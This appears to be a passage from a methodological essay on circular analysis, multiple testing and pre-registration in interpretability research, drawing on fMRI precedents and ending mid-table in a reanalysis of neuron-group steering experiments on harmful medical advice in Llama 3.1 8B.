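Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brain scans. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers often pick out a region of voxels that respond to something and then analyse that region. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that using the same data to choose the region and to analyse it, which they call double dipping, can invalidate an otherwise appropriate analysis.

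Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. In 57 of them, at least one analysis was not independent of how the data were selected, and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, because the distorted result may not have been central and the distortion may have been small.

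One demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues shows that splitting the data can fail to prevent misleading results if the selection has already used all of it. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They then divided the data in half, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

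Selecting the voxels without using the test data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore exaggerated the object effect and produced a false task effect. A researcher makes the same mistake by using all the prompts to choose a "Texas" group and then setting half of them aside for testing, because those prompts already influenced the choice.

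In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that really was active, responding equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B in the same data. In 20 of 100 simulations, they found a difference between A and B that was significant at the 5% level, although none existed. Voxels whose readings in condition A were high by chance had been more likely to be selected. So even when a group is real and the search for it is statistically sound, a further claim about it can be false.

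Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a selection rule that treats two conditions alike can still favour one of them when there is more data for one than for the other. Suppose the 200 null features have a standard error of 0.05 on 400 questions about Texas and 0.10 on 100 questions about California, with independent errors. A researcher picks the ten features with the most negative sum of the two averages. Their estimated effects will average about −0.05 on Texas and −0.18 on California, so the group will seem to specialise in California only because the California estimates are noisier.

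Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from results that looked too good. One of the studies they discuss, with 13 participants, had reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain region and distress at being rejected in a game. But imperfect measurements limit how high a correlation can be:

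observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

With plausible reliabilities of 0.8 for a personality scale and 0.7 for a scan, even a perfect relationship would give a measured correlation of only about 0.75. Vul and colleagues found 274 significant correlations in 55 articles, many above that limit, and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 who replied, 28 had selected voxels because they correlated with the behavioural measure, and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

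Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) disputed the diagnosis in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren’t Voodoo*. They argued that a search of the whole brain is not an invalid two-step test, and that reporting the correlation afterwards only describes what the search found. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009) accepts that many correlations were grossly inflated, but attributes this mainly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds.

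A researcher choosing a feature group can test all 200 features, correct for the number of tests, and validly conclude that at least one feature has an effect. But the correction does not make the estimated size accurate. With a standard error of 0.05 nats, an estimate must be at least 0.18 nats in either direction to pass a two-sided Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by 200. A feature with a true effect of −0.10 nats can therefore pass with the correct sign only if the estimate exaggerates its effect by at least 80%. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error and lower the threshold to 0.09 nats, so the same feature could pass without an exaggerated estimate.

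Two years later, psychologists raised a broader problem. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly increases the rate of false positives. They generated random data and gave an imaginary researcher four kinds of freedom, listed in *Questionable research practices*: choosing among outcome measures, choosing the sample size, adding control variables, and reporting only some of the conditions. A researcher who studies feature groups has close equivalents of at least three of these in choosing the readout, the number of prompts and which groups to report.

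### Plausible explanations of random networks

In a well-known 2009 demonstration, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, and the apparent response disappeared when the researchers made the correction.

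*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In the studies it covers, five kinds of method produced plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing: probing, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery, causal abstraction, and feature attribution (which highlights the parts of an input that mattered most).

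They also ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised version of BERT, an older language model from Google. Several summary dimensions of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on.

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing each finding with results from the same method on randomised networks. The researcher runs the whole method on many randomised versions of the network, then ranks the trained network's score among theirs, just as a group's score is ranked among those of its control groups to get a p-value.

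They tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. For the geographical location of places, the last layers of a small Pythia model clearly beat versions of the model that kept the learned word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. With so few random networks, a layer has to beat every one of them to pass at the 5% level, so the test may miss real differences. The later BERT layers did show a growing lead over the random networks on sentiment, though it was not significant.

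The random networks raise a different problem from the dead salmon. A random network scrambles its input but keeps some of the information in it, so a probe can probably still detect words such as "wonderful" and "awful". That result will hold up on new sentences because the information is in the activations. Testing on new prompts protects against chance patterns in the original prompts, but it cannot show that the network learned what the researcher found.

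For feature groups, the randomised comparison is most useful for testing claims about coherence and labels. A researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on a randomised model, apply the same grouping rule, and see whether another language model rates the resulting groups as coherent as those from the trained model. The comparison is less useful for ablation effects, because a randomised model has no preference for "Austin" that ablation could reduce.

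Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a very low bar. They argue more broadly that many interpretability questions have no unique answer, because several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed and how to measure error. They would then report the range of explanations that fit, with their uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues present this as a tentative framework but give no procedure for calculating such a range for feature groups.

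### One behaviour analysed in 15,840 ways

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much analytic choices can change a conclusion. The study examined circuits found by a discovery algorithm rather than feature groups. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent auditors using the same tool on the same model would submit compatible explanations to a regulator. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification.

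Mahale varied seven choices: the algorithm's objective, the kind of ablation, the source of the altered prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale registered the analysis plan and success criteria before the main run. Every run with one of the objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations.

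A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where it mainly lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). For 8,279 combinations, no circuit passed the size threshold. The other 7,561 each gave a statement, and 73.2% of the pairs of statements disagreed. The most common statements were that the behaviour depended on a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1% of the statements) and that it depended on a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%). A researcher who already favoured either account could have found thousands of defensible analyses to support it.

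The median pair of circuits also shared only 4% of its connections. The circuits behaved differently too, since whether one answered a prompt correctly barely predicted whether another would (Cohen's kappa 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Standardising one choice did not solve the problem, as the next table shows.

| Held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
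| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |

Circuit size results from the other choices, so an analyst does not set it directly. It explains much of the disagreement because the statement includes a size class. It also limits overlap, since a circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can have at most 0.1% of their combined connections in common. The headline figures of 73.2% and 4% therefore partly reflect comparing very small circuits with very large ones.

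Pooling circuits of different sizes also reverses the comparison with random circuits. When pooled, statements from random circuits disagreed in 67.7% of pairs, less often than those from discovered circuits. This is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every part of the model and always gives the same statement. Among circuits of the same size, statements from discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and those from random circuits in 42.3%. The discovered circuits are therefore more stable than random ones and carry information about the model.

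The 27.5% disagreement rate makes the discovered circuits look more stable than they are. At 5,000 and 10,000 connections, all the discovered circuits produced the same statement, and so did all the random ones. Leaving out those two sizes and recalculating from Mahale's figures gives about 45% disagreement for discovered circuits and 70% for random ones. The discovered circuits were also more uniform only at sizes up to 200 connections, while the random circuits were more uniform between 500 and 2,000.

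The study is limited to one small model and one task, and a planned replication on a Pythia model had not been run when the paper appeared. One metric lost 0.3% of its combinations to discarding and another lost 77.9%, so just over half of the surviving statements came from a single metric. The study also counts every combination equally, although analysts probably use the default settings far more often than unusual ones. Two randomly chosen analysts might therefore agree more often than two combinations chosen at random from the grid.

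Mahale studied sets of connections, so neither the 73.2% nor the 4% is an estimate for feature groups. Researchers form a group of "Texas" features by a different procedure, and its label doesn't specify layers or size. The study's design and the caution it supports still apply to feature groups. Researchers can combine grouping rules, readouts and ablations in many defensible ways, and they cannot assume that fixing one of these choices will settle the result. The reversed comparison with random circuits is another reason to match groups in size before comparing them.

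### Grouping as exploration

Researchers can reasonably reply that grouping is a way of exploring a model and need not meet the standards of a test. Patel and colleagues describe circuit tracing as "a tool for hypothesis generation". Nobody could list the useful groups in an unfamiliar graph beforehand, and a researcher who never regrouped features after learning about them would miss most of what the graph can show. Makin and Orban de Xivry consider exploratory analysis entirely appropriate if researchers declare it, and a valuable reason for further research, but they don't think it can support strong conclusions.

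The defence holds when a paper presents the groups as proposals and reports how many others the researchers tried. It also holds for the exploratory part of a study that has a separate test. The test does not always need new prompts. Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept using the same data for selection and testing if the selection could not have favoured the result when there was no real effect. Patel and colleagues' groups for intermediate places nearly meet this condition, because a language model formed them from descriptions of the features, without access to the effects of ablating them. Ablating the groups could then have made the correct answer more or less likely.

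Groups chosen after the results mislead when researchers form them by exploration and then describe them as if they had been tested. Exploration alone is enough to report a group as an exploratory finding, but reporting it as a test result requires evidence that had no part in forming the group.

| Exploration supports | Exploration does not support |
|---|---|
| "On these 100 prompts, ablating these ten features lowered the readout by 0.10 nats on average." | "These features support the correct answer on questions about capitals (p < 0.001)." |
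| "We named the group 'say Denver' because ablating it lowered 'Denver' most." | "Ablating the 'say Denver' group lowered 'Denver', which confirms the label." |
| "Dividing the features by the sign of their effect gives two sets, which may have different roles." | "The model has a supporting population and a suppressing population." |
| "Of the 40 groups we tried, these five had the clearest effects." | "The model performs the task with these five groups." |

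The left-hand sentences describe only what the researchers did and saw, so they are true even if every effect is a chance result of the prompts used. The right-hand sentences extend the result to claims about new prompts, the label or the model as a whole.

Patel and colleagues' search through 1,000 Wikipedia sentences is a fair example of exploration. Besides the sentence about the North Fork, they found one about an animated film that won "the Academy Award for Best". The model's likely continuations were different award categories, and the graph had a group for each. The researchers suggest that the model was preparing several answers in parallel. They present the two graphs as a proof of concept and disclose how they selected them. Such graphs exist and merit an experiment, but how often language models prepare several answers at once remains unknown, because the researchers read only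 the ten graphs most likely to look interesting.

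## Fixing the groups before the test

A researcher can avoid circular analysis by settling every choice that could influence the result before seeing it, then running the test once. For a feature group, the steps are:

1. Write down the grouping rule, the label, the readout, the kind of ablation, the predicted direction of the effect and the result that would count as a failure.
2. Form candidate groups on the discovery prompts, exploring as freely as seems useful. Any new group that turns up needs its own label and prediction before it goes further.
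3. Use the validation prompts to settle membership, the number of clusters and the strength of the intervention.
4. Freeze the groups by saving the feature numbers, the version of the dictionary, the labels and the analysis code in a dated file.
5. Run the joint ablation once on the held-out prompts, for the groups and for their control groups.
6. Report every frozen group, including those with no effect or with an effect in the wrong direction.

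Wang's study of writer and canceller heads followed this pattern, with separate prompts for the shortlist, the roles and the test. Predicting the direction in step 1 matters because a researcher who picks the side of a one-sided 5% test after seeing the result has a false positive rate of 10%.

### Splitting the prompts

With separate prompts, a group cannot pass just because it fits quirks of the prompts used to select it. Whether the test also covers new cities and wordings depends on how the researcher divides the prompts. Suppose 12 Texan cities and six wordings of the question give 72 prompts. A random split into three sets of 24 will put every wording and most of the cities in all three sets, so the held-out set will contain almost no new cities or wordings. A stricter split gives each set four cities and two wordings of its own, but this leaves only eight prompts per set and 48 unused.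 If the prompts are independent and equally variable, the standard error on the held-out set is 1.7 times as large as with the random split. Writing more prompts is usually the easiest way to reduce it.

Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 for every gradient, intervention and estimate. On the second set, features selected by estimated effect had larger average ablation effects than features selected by correlation or by a probe. Chance patterns in the selection prompts cannot explain this difference, because the ablation effects were measured on other prompts.

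The protection ends when a researcher revises the group after a failed test and tests it again. If the researcher tests up to five versions, each on fresh prompts, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 23%. Testing every version on the same held-out prompts can be worse, because the researcher can use earlier results on those prompts to revise the group. After the first revision, those prompts are validation prompts, and the researcher needs new ones for the test.

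### Cross-fitting when prompts are few

With only 100 prompts, a split may leave too few for either purpose. Cross-fitting uses each prompt for both, but never to test a group that it helped to form:

1. Divide the prompts into five folds of 20.
2. Form the group on four folds and measure its joint effect on the fifth.
3. Repeat until every fold has served once as the test.
4. Average the 100 effects.

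If the joint effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across prompts, this average has a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 0.07 for a test on one held-out half. Each group is also defined using 80 prompts instead of 50.

Each of the five folds may produce a different group, and the average then describes the grouping rule rather than any one group. The standard error is only approximate because any two of the groups share 60 of the prompts that formed them. The grouping can't be done by hand, because it has to run five times and an annotator would remember the previous fold.

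All examples from a template should stay in the same fold. Merin (2026) scored probes this way in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a study of whether language models compute values they never write down, so that each probe was tested on kinds of problem it had not seen.

### Shuffling the data and repeating everything

A permutation test compares the real result with results from data in which the researcher has destroyed the relationship of interest. If the group is supposed to distinguish questions about Texas from questions about California, the researcher shuffles the state labels among the questions. The researcher must then repeat the whole procedure on each shuffled dataset, including the step that forms the groups.

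The earlier example of 200 features with no true effect shows why. The ten most negative averaged −0.10 nats on the prompts that selected them. If each prompt's effects are as likely to be positive as negative, a researcher can create a null dataset by tossing a coin for every prompt and, on tails, reversing the signs of all 200 effects. This preserves the correlations between features. The researcher then picks the ten most negative features again, records their average, and repeats this 999 times:

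p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as extreme) / 1,000

The shuffled averages will also be around −0.10, because they come from picking the best ten, so the p-value will usually be unremarkable. If the researcher instead keeps the original ten features and reverses signs only in the final test, the shuffled averages will centre on zero with a spread of about 0.016. The real average will then look far from chance, with a p-value of 0.001, the smallest possible.

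Shuffling corrects the p-value for selection but not the size of the effect, which remains −0.10. Shuffling takes little compute if the researcher has stored every member's effect and the selection is simple arithmetic. It takes a lot if each repetition needs new ablations, and it is nearly impossible if a person forms the groups.

Training a sparse autoencoder hundreds of times would take too long, but a few null versions can still be useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts kept random values. The fully trained ones reconstructed the model's activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better in only 20 at causal editing, which changes the model's behaviour through the features. With three training seeds per version, the tests could easily have missed real differences in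 the other ten. Even so, a successful intervention is weaker evidence for a learned dictionary if a partly random one does nearly as well.

### Labels from someone who has not seen the effects

An ablation's effect can influence the name a researcher gives a group, as in the "say Denver" example. To prevent this, the researcher can have another person or a language model name the group from the texts that activate its members and the tokens they promote, without seeing the ablation results.

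The label can still be wrong, for instance if the labeller guesses the expected reasoning from the prompt. Mixing in control groups of random features helps detect guessing. If the labeller confidently names these too, the names contain little information. This check takes a second person's time or a few more calls to a language model.

### Correcting for many tests

A study that tests ten frozen groups has ten chances of a false positive. The table shows the six lowest p-values from an invented example. The other four are all above 0.10.

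| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Without correction, all six groups pass at the 5% level. The Bonferroni limit for ten tests is 0.005, and only two groups pass it. This limit keeps the chance of any false positive among the ten tests to at most 5%.

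The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure multiplies that limit by each group's rank. It finds the last row whose p-value is within its limit, here the fifth, and passes every group up to and including that row. The fourth group therefore passes even though its p-value, 0.021, exceeds its own limit. The procedure keeps the expected share of false positives among the passing groups to at most 5% if the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version that allows any dependence would pass only the first group.

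Bonferroni suits a paper that makes a separate claim about each group. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for a shortlist for further testing, because it misses fewer real effects. Guo and colleagues applied Benjamini-Hochberg within each of their eleven tasks when selecting features, so the limit on the false discovery rate, whether 5% or another level, applies to each task separately.

Neither correction fixes a circular test. The ten null features were more than six naive standard errors from zero, so they would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. The corrections also don't account for tests that the researcher ran but did not count.

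### Tests that allow for clustering

Clustering puts similar things together, so the averages of two clusters will differ even in pure noise. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 units with random measurements, divided each into three clusters and compared two of them. An ordinary test found far too many significant differences.

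Gao and colleagues also show that dividing the units in half does not help. A researcher can cluster the first half, assign each unit in the second half to the cluster it most resembles, and test only the second half. But the assignment uses the same measurements that the test compares, so it recreates the difference.

Researchers can test feature groups on held-out data by splitting the prompts. Each feature keeps the group it received on the discovery prompts, and the held-out prompts provide new measurements of it. Clustering half of the features and testing the other half is not a valid split.

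If no second set of measurements exists, Gao and colleagues' test can replace the split. In simplified form, its p-value is

p = probability of a difference at least this large, given that the algorithm returned these two clusters

calculated as if the true averages were equal. To find it, the test moves the two clusters together or apart, leaves everything else unchanged and checks when the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one of their examples the clusters are 4 units apart, and the algorithm would return them at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore asks whether 4 is surprising among distances above 2.8, instead of among all distances. Suppose for illustration that each unit has two measurements, and that the difference in each has a standard error of 1. The ordinary p-value would be 0.0003 and the corrected one 0.017.

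The exact test assumes normally distributed noise that has a known variance and is independent between units, but feature effects measured on the same prompts are unlikely to be independent. To keep the calculation feasible, the test also conditions on more than the clusters, which can reduce its power. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the approach to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to testing one measured variable at a time. ADAG runs k-means on positions derived from a table of similarities, not on the original measurements, so the k-means test would not apply to it directly.

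### Data thinning

Data thinning divides each measurement, instead of the set of prompts, into two independent parts. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, give the recipe for several common distributions. For a normally distributed measurement x with known variance σ², an even division is

first part = random draw from a normal distribution with mean x/2 and variance σ²/4

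second part = x − first part

Suppose a feature's average effect is −0.10 nats with a standard error of 0.05. The researcher splits this estimate into two parts. The first is drawn at random from a distribution with mean −0.05 and standard deviation 0.025, and the second is the remainder. If the first part is −0.07, the second is −0.03. The researcher forms groups using the first parts of all the features and tests them on the second parts. Doubling a part puts it back on the original scale, with a standard error of 0.07, the same as if the researcher had used half the prompts.

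If the assumed variance is too small, some of the noise that influenced the grouping remains in the test. For example, if the researcher assumed a standard error of 0.04 when it was 0.05, the two parts would have a correlation of 0.22. When features are correlated, the researcher needs their full covariance matrix. Single yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the model answered one prompt correctly, cannot be thinned.

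*Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) points out that ordinary splitting fails when observations depend on each other or when a researcher wants a conclusion about each unit. Thinning could also help someone who has only a paper's published averages and standard errors. Most researchers who study feature groups can write more prompts, so they can split the prompts instead, which serves the same purpose with fewer assumptions.

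### Reporting every reasonable grouping

A frozen group still depends on the researcher's choice of grouping rule and number of clusters. If three rules and four numbers of clusters are defensible, the researcher could freeze all 12 groupings and test each on the held-out prompts. If ablating the "Texas" group lowers the readout by between 0.9 and 2.8 nats in all 12, the sign of the effect does not depend on which of these groupings is used, but its size does. If ablation lowers the readout in only five, the researcher should report that before showing a diagram of one of them.

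Testing every reasonable grouping and reporting all the results prevents a researcher from publishing only the most favourable one. The researcher still has to decide which groupings are reasonable, and the list belongs in the plan, as in Mahale's registered grid of analyses. The main drawbacks are the extra computing time and a result that is harder to summarise.

### What new prompts cannot repair

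Testing on held-out prompts shows whether a result extends to more prompts of the same kind, but it cannot detect a mistake present in both the original and held-out sets.

Merin trained probes to read a digit of the question from a model's internal state. On bare additions, where the prompts share a template and differ only in their numbers, a probe read both numbers with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00. On word problems with wordings the probe had not seen, it read a copied digit at the last token of the prompt with an accuracy below 0.30 in most states. Testing only on held-out additions would not have revealed this gap, although the shared template does not explain all of it, because word problems are harder in other ways too.

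A label based on a single task may not hold on others. The heads that Wang classified as cancellers on digit rules supported the correct answer on antonyms. Testing more digit prompts would only have confirmed the original label.

**A single dictionary.** *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Leask and colleagues that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one. If a "Texas" group consists of such features, it can pass tests on any number of new prompts and still have no counterpart in the smaller autoencoder's dictionary.

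*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary study of a model that flags heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The results hold up on held-out prompts with new random seeds, but the study measures only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with the alternative, several supposedly important components have a negligible or negative effect, and the central claim fails.

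The first three problems need new templates, tasks or dictionaries, and the fourth needs a second readout. A label that is too vague has to be rewritten.

### A label that can fail

A group labeled "Texas-related context" is compatible with almost any result. If ablating the group makes "Austin" less likely, a researcher can say that the model needed the context. If nothing changes, they can say the context was redundant, and if "Austin" becomes more likely, they can say the context was competing with it.

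A better label is "carries the information that the named city is in Texas". A researcher can attach predictions to it, each of which would be false if a rival label were correct. The thresholds here are illustrative, and none of the cities were used to form the group.

| Prediction for ablating the group | Rival explanation it would expose |
|---|---|
| On questions about the capital of the state containing El Paso or Lubbock, "Austin" falls relative to "Sacramento" by at least 1 nat more than under the control groups | The group represents Dallas |
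| On questions about the largest city in the same state, "Houston" falls relative to "Los Angeles" by at least 0.5 nats more than under the control groups | The group promotes the word "Austin" |
| After "She moved from Dallas to Paris, the capital of", the score of "France" relative to "Germany" changes by less than 0.3 nats | Removing the group damages the model's knowledge of places in general |

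If the second prediction fails and the other two succeed, the researcher must give up the label. A replacement label, such as "say Austin", is a new hypothesis and needs its own held-out prompts. The researcher should use the validation prompts to set the thresholds, because a threshold chosen with no idea of the likely effect may be too high or too low to test the prediction.

### Pre-registration in practice

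Pre-registration means recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the criteria for success before running the study. Merin did this by freezing the thresholds and the possible verdicts in a commit, a saved version of the project's files, before each run. An appendix to Merin's paper lists each analysis with its status and outcome. "Pre-registered" analyses had frozen thresholds, "exploratory" analyses had a decision rule in the code but no frozen registration, "pilot" analyses served to design a later study, and "post hoc" analyses came afterwards. The post hoc entries also record whether Merin wrote down how to read the result before seeing it.

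The main tests concern values such as a + b in a problem whose answer is a + b − c. Some check whether the model's state contains the sum itself, not only copies of a and b. Others check whether the state holds a + b when the problem adds and a − b when it subtracts. A "clamp" replaces the part of the state that encodes the value with the corresponding part from another problem, to test whether the model uses that value. Several results in the appendix were unfavourable or inconclusive.

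| Analysis | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Is the unwritten sum present? First study | Pre-registered | Unclear: 0.118, below the threshold of 0.15 |
| The same question, second study | Pre-registered, with a threshold set after the first study | Word problems passed the lower threshold, bare additions failed |
| Operation test, tried where the model was about to write the value | Pre-registered | Failed to detect the value |
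| Why that test failed | Exploratory | Even random functions of the two numbers were readable, with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Replacement operation test in small networks | Pre-registered | Detected the value, but not specific: one false positive in 270 simulated datasets |
| Sensitivity of one form of clamp | Pre-registered | Uninformative |
| Where a weak effect found in 8% of pairs arises | Post hoc, no rule | Mostly at the equals sign |

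An earlier version of the operation failed on a case with a known answer, which readers would not know if they saw only the test of the replacement operation. Merin froze the replacement before trying it on new cases, and it passed two of them before Merin applied it to the main question. Merin dropped one planned case because the model's accuracy was 0.78, below the required 0.80, and then chose another model. The paper discloses this substitution, so readers can decide how much it matters.

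Registration did not guarantee a sound design. In one study, the frozen code required an accuracy of 0.90 where the registered plan required 0.50, and Merin corrected the code after the first run. In another, the registered rule led to the verdict that the model did not use the unwritten sum. The rule relied on a comparison that later proved weak, and the verdict became unclear after a post hoc comparison with random directions. Merin reports both verdicts and calls the question unresolved. A commit is also weaker evidence than a registration held by an outside body, because the researcher controls the repository.

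Disclosing how a single example was chosen can be just as informative. Guo and colleagues open their paper with a model completing the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard method ranks first hardly changes the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raises it from 0.349 to 0.403. They state that the example is post hoc and that their selection rule required a contrast favouring their method. The example therefore illustrates their point but is not evidence of how often such cases occur.

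### Stating the assumptions

A pre-registered test can succeed without supporting the causal claim. Lin and Liu argue that papers should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measurement supports a claim about causes. For example, a researcher who infers from a joint ablation how much the "Texas" group normally contributes must assume that no other components change their behaviour to compensate. Freezing the components suspected of compensating would test this assumption.

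Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to find out whether they do this. They chose the papers deliberately, and a single reader judged them. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions partially, and four did not state any. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness or an ablation effect as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three did so in part.

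In a second audit, two readers reviewed 30 papers and again found no such section. This is weak evidence, because they saw only abstracts and basic publication details, which reveal little about a paper's sections. The readers also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a measurement for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements. The evidence for missing sections therefore comes mainly from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu do not treat as an estimate for the whole field.

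They ask for five things:

- The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim.
- If it does, the abstract names the strategy that supports the claim.
- A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons to believe each one.
- Each core assumption comes with a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
- The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

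Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory lists. For feature groups, the fourth requirement is the most useful, because the researcher must name an experiment to meet it.

Lan and colleagues also want a system for checking studies after publication. Their main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn an algebraic operation. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism too small for their own papers, which the field could use to develop shared guidelines. Their draft guidelines include reporting negative cases, running the method on scrambled labels, and repeating it with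 several autoencoder seeds and prompt templates. They say the platform depends on users they have not yet recruited.

### The cost to exploration

The usual objection to fixing a plan in advance is that interpretability is too young. Researchers do not yet know which groups, readouts or thresholds make sense, so a plan could commit them to the wrong ones and discourage them from following a surprise. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from starting in a free-form way, but argue that drafting standards early will expose disagreements while the literature is still small enough to organise. They also respond to the worry that methods change too quickly, saying that general ones such as patching and steering are likely to last. Lin and Liu add that under their proposal, researchers would only have to state what their interventions already assume.

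*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, goes further and credits numerical thresholds set before the analysis with three of its most useful results, because they made failures "sharp instead of negotiable". One result was that a fast estimate of patching effects ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training. Without a threshold, a researcher could have attributed such a discrepancy to noise. This is one project's account of its own work, and it cannot show what would have happened without the thresholds.

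The objection is most convincing when a researcher has to set a threshold without any earlier results to base it on. Merin's first result narrowly missed the threshold of 0.15, which may be due as much to the choice of threshold as to the model. Pilots and validation prompts reduce that problem, and the procedure doesn't limit exploration with the discovery prompts. It adds a dated file, a set of prompts that nobody has looked at, and one more run.

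## Checking a published result on harmful medical advice

Arora and colleagues also used ADAG, their method for clustering neurons by attribution profile, to study why Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes gives harmful medical advice. They formed 20 groups of neurons, changed the activity of one group at a time, and counted how often the model encouraged a user to take pills without checking what they were. The main text shows only five of the groups, but the appendix reports all 20, so readers can redo the statistics and see what the main text omits.

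### The experiment

Chowdhury and colleagues found the prompt in 2025 and reported that it drew a harmful answer 5.5% of the time. When they tested about 150 variants with similar meanings, the rate ranged from 0% to 88.5%.

Arora and colleagues traced every variant, starting from the last token before the model's answer, and clustered the neurons into 20 groups. They then steered each group on the original prompt by multiplying its neurons' activations by 0 or 2 at every token position. They sampled 50 answers for each setting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was coherent English.

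| Group | Label | Neurons | Harmful at 0 | Harmful at 2 | Incoherent at 0 | Incoherent at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | | | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| C3 | pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| C9 | ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% | 7% | 13% |
| C16 | urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% | 0% | 9% |
| C8 | medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 16% |
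| C1 | unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% | 12% | 10% |

The unsteered rate of 28% is five times the rate that Chowdhury and colleagues reported for the same prompt. The most likely reason is that Arora and colleagues used a different judge with different instructions. They don't report checking the judge against human ratings, so the absolute rates aren't very reliable. The differences between settings are more reliable because the same judge scored all of them.

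Incoherence rates such as 5% and 21% cannot be shares of 50 answers, which would be multiples of 2%. Every rate in the full table fits if the researchers replaced incoherent answers until they had 50 coherent ones and then rounded the rates down, although the paper describes no such step. In that case, the harmful rates cover only coherent answers.

### Which effects survive correction

The published table gives the unsteered rate as 28 ± 6%, and the ± 6% matches one standard error for 50 answers. The 95% intervals are 17% to 42% for the unsteered rate, 76% to 94% for C3 at 0, 79% to 96% for C9 at 2, and 0% to 7% for each of the two settings with no harmful answers.

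Fisher's exact test can compare each of the 40 settings (20 groups at two strengths) with the unsteered answers. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples of 50 had the same underlying rate. Nine settings have p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction for 40 tests lowers that threshold to 0.05 / 40, or 0.00125.

| Setting | Harmful answers, of 50 | p-value against 14 of 50 | Within the Bonferroni limit |
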